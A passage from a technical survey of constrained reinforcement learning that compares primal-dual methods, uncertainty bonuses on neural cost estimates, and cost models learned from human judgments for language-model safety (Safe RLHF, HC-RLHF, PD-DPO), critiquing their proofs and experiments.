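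The rule needs the slack as an input, and a designer who overestimates it may set a penalty too weak to prevent violations. Other recent work tries to reduce the dependence on the slack or on Slater's condition. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026), the multiplier accumulates only the positive estimated excesses, so safe episodes cannot lower it. *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) drops Slater's condition, even when an adversary chooses the rewards and constraints, and computes one geometric projection per episode instead of solving a full optimization problem.

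| Method | Cost estimate | Slack | Regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | Optimistic | Known | K^(13/14) | K^(13/14) |
| *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* | Optimistic, plus a margin | Known | K^(5/6) | Polylogarithmic |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Optimistic | Not needed | √K | √K |
| Zhou and colleagues, returned policies | Optimistic planning, pessimistic test | Must exist | K^(3/4) | √K |
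| Stradi and colleagues | Optimistic | Known | √K | √K |

The regret of Ghosh and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues is the ordinary signed kind. The other three count only shortfalls.

### Whether a margin or a bonus is enough

Neither a margin nor a cost bonus stops the swings. If the gradual method in example A runs with a margin of 0.1 and no damping, the risky share still peaks above 90% in every swing, although the signed violation soon becomes negative. The margin moves the center of the circle but leaves its size about the same. A cost bonus has a similar effect because it changes the multiplier value at which the planner switches.

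Damping, the search and the two-valued multiplier do not remove the need for cautious cost estimates either. With optimistic estimates, all of these methods tend to exceed the budget while data are scarce, which is why most of the violation bounds in the table grow with K. Cautious estimates can remove that part of the excess if something else already keeps each episode's policy close to its estimated budget.

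### When one policy has to be deployed

Most multiplier theorems cover a mixture of all the policies in the run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the mixture satisfies the constraint only on average over the random draw. In the greedy run of example A with the margin of 0.1, the mixture costs 0.15, comfortably within budget. But an operator who draws one policy from it and installs it has a 30% chance of getting one that costs 0.5 from then on. Keeping the last policy is no safer, because its cost depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

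Storing all the policies can also become impractical. In example B, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* could return a mixture of more than 43 million policies, though many would be identical.

In small problems, an operator with a good model of the transitions can average the visit frequencies of all the policies to get a single policy with the mixture's expected cost. In example A, this turns the alternating run into the even split. I don't see how to do the same with thousands of neural networks, since averaging their weights doesn't guarantee the same expected cost.

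The alternative is to use regularization to make the current policy itself approach the best one, a property called last-iterate convergence. When the values are known, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* proves that the policy is within ε of the optimal reward and of the budget after on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* uses a margin to reduce the violation to zero after about 1/ε⁴ episodes.

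Lu and colleagues reduce the count further for problems with discounted rewards and no fixed end. They begin with the dual function D(λ), which has a kink wherever two policies tie, as at 1.6 in example A. Adding entropy to the reward makes the best policy unique at every price, so the kink disappears and ordinary gradient descent on the price works. Their algorithm alternates n policy updates with one damped step on the multiplier. If the first policy is accurate enough, the number of policy updates is of order

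1/ε^(2 + 3/2ⁿ),

which is 1/ε^3.5 for n = 1 and approaches 1/ε² as n grows. Without an accurate first policy, the count for n = 1 is 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, these come to about 3,200, 100 and 100,000 updates, compared with ten billion for the earlier result. The proofs also drop the usual requirement that every state be a possible starting state. On a two-action problem much like example A, their method converged while a standard primal-dual method kept swinging.

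The algorithm uses the true expected cost of each policy, so its cost estimate is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. These rates give no guarantee for an agent that has to learn costs from data.

Once a policy has stopped changing, an operator can test it by running it for about 8,300 six-step episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true expected cost is then no more than 0.1 above the measured average, with 99% confidence. If the policy is still changing, the result applies only to the version the operator froze for the test.

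## Uncertainty bonuses for neural cost estimates

A robot that measures its joint angles and speeds almost never returns to exactly the same state. Nearly every visit count would be zero or one, so a count-based bonus would stay near its maximum however long the robot trained. The agent has to generalize from similar states, as neural networks do, and it needs another way to measure how uncertain its estimates are.

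### Disagreement in place of counts

The usual substitute is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. The networks can be either cost critics, which predict the future cost Q_C(s, a) of taking action a in state s, or dynamics models, which predict the next state and let the agent simulate whole episodes. Either way, the bonus is a coefficient κ times the standard deviation σ(s, a) of the predictions.

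If each network trains on its own random resample of the data, the networks' disagreement shrinks with the number of tries, as a count-based bonus does. Suppose the risky action in example A costs 0 or 1 with equal chance and has been tried n times. The networks' predictions then have a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, or 0.05 after 100 tries. Multiplying this by κ = 2.7 gives about 0.14, the Hoeffding width for 100 tries.

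Many methods instead train every network on the same data and vary only the initial weights. Networks that fit the data closely can all predict the observed average after very few tries. If the first observed cost is 0, they may all predict 0, and the bonus vanishes even though the agent has almost no data.

### Where the bonus enters

Let Q̄_C be the average prediction of the critics. A primal-dual algorithm then uses two formulas, a loss that the policy minimizes and an update for the multiplier:

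loss(π) = E[ λ (Q̄_C(s, a) + κ₁ σ(s, a)) − Q_R(s, a) ]

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ + κ₂ σ̄ − τ))

Here Q_R is the predicted future reward, Ĉ is the estimated cost of an episode, and σ̄ is the average disagreement about that cost. Either coefficient can be zero. In example A, with a bonus of 0.3 on the risky action, the four combinations lead to different long-run behavior.

| Bonus in | Multiplier settles near | Risky share | True cost | Reward |
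|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither formula | 1.6 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Policy loss only | 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Multiplier update only | 1.6 | 31% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Both | 1.0 | 31% | 0.16 | 0.45 |

A bonus in the policy loss alone does not lower the average cost, because the multiplier falls until the measured cost is back at the budget, but it does change which actions the agent takes. If example A also has the well-measured third action with reward 0.9 and cost 0.5, the agent switches to that action and earns 0.55, still at a cost of 0.25. A bonus in the multiplier update alone works like a margin and gives the policy no reason to prefer well-measured actions. λ multiplies the bonus in the policy loss, so that bonus gives no protection in the first episodes if λ starts at zero.

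*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) adds an empirical Bernstein bound on sampling error to the cost estimate it uses for the multiplier, and separately assumes a limit on the error from data that do not match the current policy. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) adds k standard deviations to the average of its critics and compares the result with the budget to decide which objective to optimize next. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) averages its critics without a bonus, which reduces noise in the estimate but does not raise it.

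### Two early methods

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, built the caution into the training of a single critic. The cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise, so the critic predicts the probability of failure. Besides fitting the data, the training objective raises the predictions for actions the current policy would take and lowers them for actions in the data, with a weight α. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

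Q_C(s, a) = target + α (π(a | s) / b(a | s) − 1),

where b(a | s) is how often the data contain action a in state s. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the added term is never negative, so the critic overestimates on average. If the data contain the risky action 20% of the time and the policy takes it 50% of the time, the risky action's estimate rises by 1.5α and the safe action's falls by 0.375α. The added term measures how far the policy has moved from the data. It does not depend on the amount of data, so with the same percentages it would be 1.5α after a million tries too.

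The raised estimate enters both formulas, and the agent also redraws any action whose predicted risk is too high. Bharadhwaj and colleagues bound the failure probability of each new policy by

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here χ is the allowed probability, ζ the sampling error, Δ the average overestimate, γ the discount factor and δ the limit on how far one update can move the policy. The quantity ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, Δ must be 14 times ε_C to cancel the final term, and the training objective does not ensure this. In five simulated robot domains, the method cut catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

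Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned dynamics model. They proved that the cost predicted by the model, plus a penalty for the distance between learned and true transitions, bounds the true cost. For finite problems the penalty is again a count-based bonus, and they note that it can be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint. Their practical algorithm, CAP, therefore uses κ u(s, a), where u is an uncertainty statistic of the model, and adjusts κ after each episode:

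κ ← max(0, κ + α (cost of the episode − τ)).

This is the multiplier update applied to the coefficient of the bonus, with α now the step size. The identity for the multiplier still holds, so the total excess cost is at most the rise in κ divided by α. But κ rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, and it falls whenever the agent stays below. With κ set this way, the inflated cost is no longer a confidence bound, and the proof of safety no longer applies. In a gridworld, CAP had no violations during training. In control tasks with state or image inputs, it needed fewer samples and had fewer unsafe episodes than methods without a dynamics model.

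### The cost penalty in SOOPER

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, derive a coefficient that makes the inflated cost an upper bound. Their algorithm, SOOPER, assumes that the next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν. The learned model gives a prediction μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a) for each of the d coordinates of the state. The model is calibrated if, with high probability, f lies within βσ of μ in every coordinate, for every state and action. The upper-confidence cost is

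c⁺ = c + κ‖σ(s, a)‖, with κ = c_max · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d) β/ν,

where c_max is the largest cost of one step, or a bound on the model's kernel if that is larger. A discounted version of the value-difference lemma shows why this is enough.

1. The model's estimate with c⁺, minus the true cost, is a discounted sum over simulated steps. Each step contributes κ‖σ‖ plus γ times the error in expected future cost from predicting the next state with μ instead of f.
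2. By calibration, μ and f are at most β‖σ‖ apart.
3. If two Gaussians with standard deviation ν have means a distance x apart, the average of any function with values between 0 and M differs between them by at most Mx/ν. Future cost is such a function, with M = c_max/(1 − γ).
4. The error at each step is therefore at most c_max · γ/(1 − γ) · β‖σ‖/ν, which κ‖σ‖ covers.

The factor 1 + √d comes from a general lemma in earlier work and is not needed here. The division by ν has a larger effect. The proof allows future cost to jump between neighboring states, for example between just missing an obstacle and hitting it, and only the noise smooths the jump, so the coefficient grows without limit as the noise shrinks. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, d = 4, β = 2 and ν = 0.1, κ is 5,940. A model uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 5.9 to the cost of a step whose cost is at most 1.

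If the agent must also learn the cost function, Wendl and colleagues replace c with the predicted cost plus β times the uncertainty of that prediction. The bonus then has the same two parts as in the count-based case, one for the cost and one for the transitions.

The bound requires the noise to be independent and Gaussian, and the dynamics to come from a function class whose complexity has a known limit. The analysis also assumes that dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known constants. For Gaussian process models, the complexity limit makes calibration provable. The experiments use neural ensembles, whose calibration is assumed, though Wendl and colleagues report that the ensembles' uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice.

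SOOPER has no multiplier while it learns online. It uses the bound to estimate the future cost of a fixed, cautious policy, which a primal-dual solver can produce beforehand. In one experiment with a real race car, the solver trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, with penalties for model uncertainty on both reward and cost.

### Choosing the worst plausible model

SOOPER penalizes all uncertainty, including uncertainty that has no effect on cost. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, instead search the set of plausible models. Their algorithm, robust constrained H-UCRL, writes each plausible model as μ + βησ. A second policy chooses η, which takes a value between −1 and 1 in each coordinate and may depend on the state and the actions. Because the constraint is a floor on utility rather than a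 cap on cost, the η that gives the lowest total utility yields the pessimistic estimate, and the η that gives the highest yields the optimistic one. Model errors that do not affect utility do not make the estimate more pessimistic. However, the method requires solving another optimization problem, and if the network that chooses η misses the worst case, the estimate is not pessimistic enough.

The setting also includes an adversary whose actions influence the next state, such as other drivers around a merging car. The agent plans with the optimistic estimates of reward and utility against the worst adversary, while the pessimistic estimates determine the adversary it trains against. Strong duality fails because the adversary that hurts reward most may differ from the one that hurts utility most, so Ganguly and colleagues use a fixed penalty weight on any shortfall in utility instead of a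 primal-dual method.

The proven bound on hard violation grows like √T over T episodes, times terms that depend on how hard the dynamics are to learn. It also contains a constant raised to the power H, the number of steps per episode. If all the smoothness constants in the formula equal 1, that constant is about 6.9, and ten steps multiply the bound by about 250 million.

In a cart-pole task with a cost limit of 30, the algorithm stayed below the limit and reached a reward near 500 after about 4,000 episodes. A baseline that ignores the constraint persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes. On a pendulum task, the baseline earned more reward but was unsafe throughout the evaluation. Comparisons with this baseline show that the penalty works, but they do not compare optimistic with pessimistic cost estimates.

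### The case for optimistic exploration

As the third action in example A showed, pessimism about cost can starve an agent of data. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, respond with ORAC, which explores with a lower-confidence cost. They build on WCSAC, a primal-dual method that limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. The policy loss and the multiplier update stay as they are in WCSAC. Only the actions that the agent takes to gather data change. ORAC moves each one a limited distance in the direction that increases

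(Q̄_R + β_R σ_R) − λ̄ (Q̄_C − β_C σ_C),

where σ_R and σ_C measure disagreement among the reward and cost critics, and Q̄_C is now the average cost in the worst episodes. The weight λ̄ is the multiplier λ, reduced when the optimistic cost is below the limit and raised when it is above. The allowed distance shrinks to zero over the course of training.

The clearest evidence comes from a small maze with a cost limit of 5. A short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and a long path always costs 4. An agent that limits the worst 5% of episodes should take the long path. When the guard appeared 15% of the time, ORAC learned the long path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. At 10%, ORAC succeeded in eight runs and WCSAC in three. Across both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.006).

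McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC converged faster, but they count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Among successful runs at 15%, WCSAC averaged about 180,000 steps and ORAC about 230,000, so ORAC's advantage there is reliability.

Differences were smaller in the larger tasks, which also used ten runs per method. In PointGoal1 and PointButton1, a simulated robot navigates around obstacles, and in CityLearn the agent manages a building's energy use, including during power outages. Each method's cost is its average over the worst episodes, as a share of all episodes.

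| Task and cost limit | Worst episodes | WCSAC reward | WCSAC cost | ORAC reward | ORAC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 50% | 33.8 | 8.7 | 34.2 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, 10 | 25% | 32.1 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 10 | 50% | 14.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 10 | 25% | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, 720 | 5% | −1,418 | 700 | −1,299 | 703 |

In the four navigation rows, every difference is smaller than the larger of its two reported spreads. The reward gap in CityLearn is about as large as WCSAC's spread of 119.

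These experiments do not show that an uncertainty bonus on cost is harmful. WCSAC guards against high costs that arise by chance in the environment, so it is conservative even where its critics agree. ORAC is optimistic about reward as well as cost. McCarthy and colleagues tried cost coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but not zero, which would have separated the two effects. They measured the policies in evaluation episodes and say that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration, so the results do not show how much cost the optimistic exploration incurred.

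### What SOOPER's experiments add

Wendl and colleagues compared cost during training for SOOPER, SAILR (another safe-exploration method), and two constrained solvers that do not guarantee safety during learning, CRPO and a primal-dual method. All four started from the same cautious policy. The tests covered five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a race car, with five runs each. SOOPER kept the largest recorded cost within the limit in every task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. On a real race car that had to get past three tires, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout.

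The primal-dual baseline lacked both the cost penalty and the fallback to the cautious policy, so this comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. A separate test on a cart-pole task isolated it by varying the penalty coefficient. Larger coefficients kept the agent within the limit more consistently but lowered reward.

SOOPER also addresses the starvation problem that motivates ORAC. It adds a reward for visiting uncertain states and actions, like the inflated reward in OptPess-LP, while keeping the cost estimate pessimistic. In the cart-pole task, the agent could not enlarge its set of safe policies when this bonus was too small. A direct test would run both kinds of exploration on the same tasks and record cost during and after training.

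### Critics that agree and are wrong

Disagreement detects only errors that differ between networks. Cost critics share a tendency to underestimate, because training favors actions with low estimated costs. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 0.5 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.35 on average. If every critic's training target includes that value, they all learn a cost that is too low, and their disagreement can stay small. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) compared estimated with true costs and found such underestimates both in CPO, which has no running multiplier, and in a primal-dual method.

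*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four critics' estimates and calls this a heuristic. The highest estimate is about one standard deviation above the average if the four errors are independent, but it equals the average if they are identical. Rare hazards are the extreme case of identical errors, because if the data contain no collisions, every critic can learn to predict zero cost for them. In CAP, raising κ does not help where u is close to zero, so κ can keep growing without making the agent safer.

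Two remedies do not rely on disagreement between critics. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* records regions where the agent incurred high costs and adds an extra cost there. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the critic to stay above a threshold for unsafe actions and for actions missing from the data. Updating the multiplier with measured costs also helps, because the multiplier rises when the true cost exceeds the budget, even if every critic predicts a cost within the budget.

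### A coefficient tuned on the test task

No theorem gives a usable κ for a neural network, so designers choose it by trial and error. McCarthy and colleagues tested five combinations of β_R and β_C on PointButton1, with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes. Only the combination in their main results met the limit, with a cost of 9.6. The other four had costs between 10.3 and 14.3. These alternatives had four runs each and the spreads were wide, so some of the difference may be noise. But the main result on that task is the best of five attempts, and a designer with a new task would not know which combination to use.

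The search for κ can also be unsafe, because every value that is too small produces a training run with violations. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine they should count toward the total. CAP avoids a separate search, but it raises κ only after exceeding the budget.

### A bonus that never shrinks

A count-based bonus tends to zero for any action the agent keeps trying, but a neural bonus may not. Networks with different initial weights can still give different estimates after long training, and the term added in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic does not depend on the amount of data. If the bonus of 0.3 in example A stayed constant, the agent would lose 0.15 of reward in every episode, so its regret would grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

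Dynamics networks often predict a variance as well as an average. Much of that variance comes from randomness in the environment, so a bonus based on it would persist however much data the agent collects. Ganguly and colleagues therefore treat disagreement between the networks as lack of knowledge and the predicted variances as noise.

Even with a calibrated model, β grows as data accumulate, so the bonus shrinks only if σ falls faster. The regret bound for SOOPER is Γ^(7/2) √N over N episodes, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The bound therefore guarantees that average regret tends to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). Γ can grow this slowly when the dynamics are smooth, but its value has not been established for neural ensembles, so the condition cannot be checked for them.

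## Cost functions learned from human judgments

The harmfulness of a text can't be measured directly, as a collision in a simulator can. To limit the harm a language model does, designers therefore train a cost model on people's judgments of the language model's responses. The cost model's scores replace the measured costs used in earlier sections, and any error in the scores carries over into the constraint.

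### Fitting a cost to comparisons

The decision problem has a single step. The prompt x is the state, a whole response y is the action, and the language model is the policy. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

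In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators compared two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. They also labeled each response safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model R(x, y), and the harmfulness comparisons and safety labels train the cost model C(x, y).

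The cost model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 rule for paired comparisons:

P(annotators call y more harmful than y′) = σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When the costs of two responses differ by 2, annotators pick the higher-cost one 88% of the time. Training adjusts the costs to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

Comparisons reveal only differences. Adding 10 to every cost leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a response fits a budget. Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to set the zero. They imagine a borderline response with cost 0 for each prompt and treat a harmful label as a comparison in which the response was worse than the borderline one. For a pair in which annotators called y the more harmful, the loss is

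−log σ(C(y) − C(y′)) − log σ(s C(y)) − log σ(s′ C(y′)),

where s and s′ are +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one.

### The constraint in Safe RLHF

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues constrain the average, requiring E[C] + d ≤ 0, where the constant d is a margin. The language model maximizes E[R] − λ(E[C] + d), and λ rises when the average cost plus the margin is above zero.

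In this average, safe responses can offset harmful ones. If a quarter of the responses have a cost of 3 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is zero.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images as input, gives the multiplier update as

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α λ_k J_C,

where J_C is a moving average of the cost model's scores and α is a learning rate. The logarithm keeps λ positive without a floor, but it also makes a small λ slow to react. When α J_C is 0.1, a multiplier of 1 rises by 0.105, and a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.001. A model that has been safe for a long time may therefore become harmful well before the price responds.

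Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and fitted a new cost model in each round. Human raters found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful than the original model. The method uses the cost scores directly, without adding a bonus for uncertainty.

### The cautious constraint in HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a bonus and then test the trained model on prompts held back from training. Their method, HC-RLHF, requires

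m + K(δ) S ≤ τ,

where m and S are the mean and standard deviation of the cost scores, δ is the allowed failure probability, and the budget τ is zero or negative. Student's t-test gives the usual upper bound on a mean from n samples as m + t(δ, n) S/√n. Here t(δ, n) is the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. HC-RLHF adds up two inflated widths of this kind:

K(δ) = 4 t(δ, B)/√B + 2 t(δ, n_s)/√n_s.

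B is the batch size and n_s is the number of held-out prompts. The interval is inflated because training evaluates many candidate models on the same data, which makes a plain interval too narrow for the selected model. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment.

They used δ = 0.1, 4,000 held-out prompts, and four processors that each handled 32 responses per step. With B = 128,

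K = 4 × 1.288/11.31 + 2 × 1.282/63.2 ≈ 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50.

The result would be 0.97 if B were 32, the number of responses on one processor, and 0.20 if B were 1,024, the number of latest scores the algorithm uses to estimate m and S.

Unlike a confidence width, K does not shrink during training, because the batch size stays the same. In example A, K = 0.50 would limit the risky action to 28% of episodes instead of 50%. Reward would fall from 0.60 to 0.42 and stay there, no matter how well the agent knew the costs.

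### The policy gradient

The multiplier form of the problem is to maximize over policies, and minimize over λ ≥ 0,

E[r̃] − λ (m + K S − τ),

where r̃ is the reward minus β log(π/π_ref), a penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref. To train the policy, the algorithm needs the gradient of this expression. For any score f that does not itself depend on the policy's parameters,

∇E[f] = E[f ∇log π].

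The drift penalty does depend on the parameters, but the extra term it contributes averages to zero. The standard deviation takes one more step. Since S² = E[C²] − m², differentiating both sides gives

∇S = (∇E[C²] − 2m ∇m) / (2S) = E[ (C² − 2mC)/(2S) · ∇log π ].

So the policy is trained as if each response earned the reward

r̃ − λC − λK (C² − 2mC)/(2S).

Chittepu and colleagues print 2E[C], which is 2m, in place of the final 2S. This is probably a typo, since the preceding line of their derivation has the correct denominator. C² − 2mC equals (C − m)² minus a constant that does not affect the gradient, so the correct term penalizes responses whose cost is far from the average. When m is negative, as the constraint intends, dividing by 2m as printed would turn this penalty into a bonus, and the most harmful responses would receive some of the largest bonuses.

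Under the correct formula, the penalty for one more unit of cost is λ(1 + K(C − m)/S). With K = 0.50, this is about 2λ for a response whose cost is two standard deviations above the average, and about zero when the cost is two standard deviations below. For responses with even lower costs, the penalty is negative. The algorithm then discourages making a very safe response safer, because that would widen the spread of costs.

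### The held-out test

After training, HC-RLHF samples responses to the held-out prompts, scores them with the cost model and computes the t-test's upper bound on their mean score. If the bound is within budget, it returns the trained model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator may go back to the base model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of returning a model whose mean score exceeds the budget is at most δ, assuming that the sample mean is normally distributed. The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of the budget τ, which is correct only when τ is zero.

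With 4,000 prompts, a candidate needs a mean score only 0.02 S below the budget to pass the test. Training aims for a margin of 0.50 S, so a candidate that meets the training constraint almost always passes.

The guarantee covers a single attempt. If an operator kept retraining after failures and each unsafe candidate had a 10% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe candidates would pass is about 65%.

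Hoeffding's inequality would remove the normality assumption, but it requires a known range for the scores. If the scores could vary over 40 units and had a standard deviation of 4, the Hoeffding width for 4,000 prompts would be 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the t-test.

### What the experiments establish

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. A larger language model compared the responses of HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 prompts.

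| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

Chance alone would rarely produce helpfulness leads this large. Excluding ties, the harmlessness leads have p-values of about 0.06 and 0.10, so the evidence is weaker for harmlessness, the quality the constraint is meant to protect.

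Another experiment tested LLaMA3.2-3B with budgets of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, using 72,000 training samples and one run per setting. HC-RLHF met every budget, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Safe RLHF targets an average cost equal to the budget, so small errors can put the average above or below it. A fixed margin might have been enough to correct this, but the comparison did not include one.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the failure rate in 30 trials on Qwen2-1.5B with a budget of zero and δ = 0.1, resampling 1,000 training points each time. No trial returned an unsafe model, which excludes only failure rates above 9.5% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 5%, 30 trials would still show no failures 21% of the time, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure. All 30 candidates were safe and passed, so the trials also do not show how often the test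 rejects an unsafe one.

### A wrong cost model passes the test

In all these experiments, "safe" means that the learned cost model gives a low average score. Let c⋆ be the cost that a correct model would assign. The true average cost is then

E[c⋆] = E[C] + E[c⋆ − C].

The t-test bounds E[C], so it covers the sampling error over prompts and responses but not E[c⋆ − C], the cost model's average error. Suppose 2% of responses contain a kind of harm that the model scores at −5 but should score at 10. The true average is then 0.3 higher than the measured one, almost four times the test's width of 0.08 when S is 4. Adding held-out prompts reduces the width but not the 0.3 error. In the extreme case, a cost model that scores every response −1 passes the test at a budget of zero with any number of prompts.

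Training can also make the error grow, because the policy, like a planner, favors responses whose costs the model underrates.

The problem is more basic in HC-RLHF, where the cost scores have no fixed zero. Chittepu and colleagues drop the safety labels from the cost model's loss and keep only the comparisons, so the human judgments don't determine which responses score below zero. A policy with an average score of −11 fails a budget of −12, but subtracting 2 from every score would make it pass, and the cost model would fit the comparisons equally well.

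Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, raise a related objection to Safe RLHF, that comparing two harmless responses raises the cost of the slightly worse one. They argue that comparisons outweigh the labels because k responses yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues print repeats both responses' labels in every comparison. With five safe responses in strict order, the worst has four comparison terms that raise its score and four label terms that lower it. If all scores start at zero, their effects cancel at first, and the label terms dominate once the other scores fall. The objection applies fully to HC-RLHF, which has no label terms.

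Pandit and colleagues had experts check how the Safe RLHF cost model classified 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. It classified only 94 as safe, although at least 714 were, often because it reacted to words such as "dangerous" in harmless answers. Such errors needlessly reduce helpfulness. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model classified 898 of 1,000 responses from their own language model as safe, and the experts judged 56 of those unsafe.

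In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) show that a learned cost model can dangerously underestimate true costs. They trained policies for simulated robots, whose true costs are known, using a multiplier method and a Bradley-Terry cost model with safety labels. The policies satisfied the learned constraint but exceeded the real budget.

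| Task and budget | Trained on true cost | Bradley-Terry cost model | With the dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

Li and colleagues trace this to the shape of the cost distribution. One collision often leads to more, so a few episodes have very high costs, but training a cost model only to rank episodes correctly does little to push their scores to extremes. For example, suppose nine episodes cost 15 and one costs 100, with a budget of 20. The average is 23.5, which is over budget. A cost model that scores the nine at −2 and the bad one at 5 ranks and labels every episode correctly, yet its average of −1.3 is within the learned budget of zero. The bad episode would have to score above 18 for the average to exceed that budget.

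The proposed remedy is a "dead zone", which trains the model to score unsafe episodes above a positive offset instead of just above zero. This provably raises the scores of unsafe episodes, but doesn't guarantee that the scores are correct. An offset of 1 worked best on two tasks, and an offset of 2 made the agent too cautious. During training, the algorithm also collects a few new labels and adjusts the offset until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labeled share. The method assumes noise-free feedback, and the convergence proof covers only the learned constraint.

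### What a bound on the cost model's error needs

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, prove a guarantee that does include this error. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. This works because, with the drift penalty, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β), so the reward can be recovered from the policy. With a multiplier λ on the cost c, r − λc can be recovered from the best policy in the same way. Given a model already trained for helpfulness, Du and colleagues can therefore train the safer policy directly on harmfulness comparisons.

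Each of the K rounds of their algorithm, PD-DPO, has three steps.

1. It trains a policy at the current multiplier.
2. It samples responses from that policy and asks people several times whether each one is safe. The share of "unsafe" answers, put through the inverse of σ, gives an estimated cost.
3. It raises or lowers the multiplier by the average estimate, with a cap at twice a known bound on the best multiplier.

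The algorithm returns one of the K policies at random. With high probability, its reward loss and its violation are each bounded by the sum of a term of order 1/√K, the error from the fresh safety labels, and the error from inferring reward and cost from comparisons. The algorithm updates the multiplier using people's labels of current responses, so the multiplier can still respond to a violation when the inferred cost is wrong. In the printed formula, the estimated cost is infinite whenever everyone agrees about a response, so clear-cut cases need many answers or a cap on the estimate.

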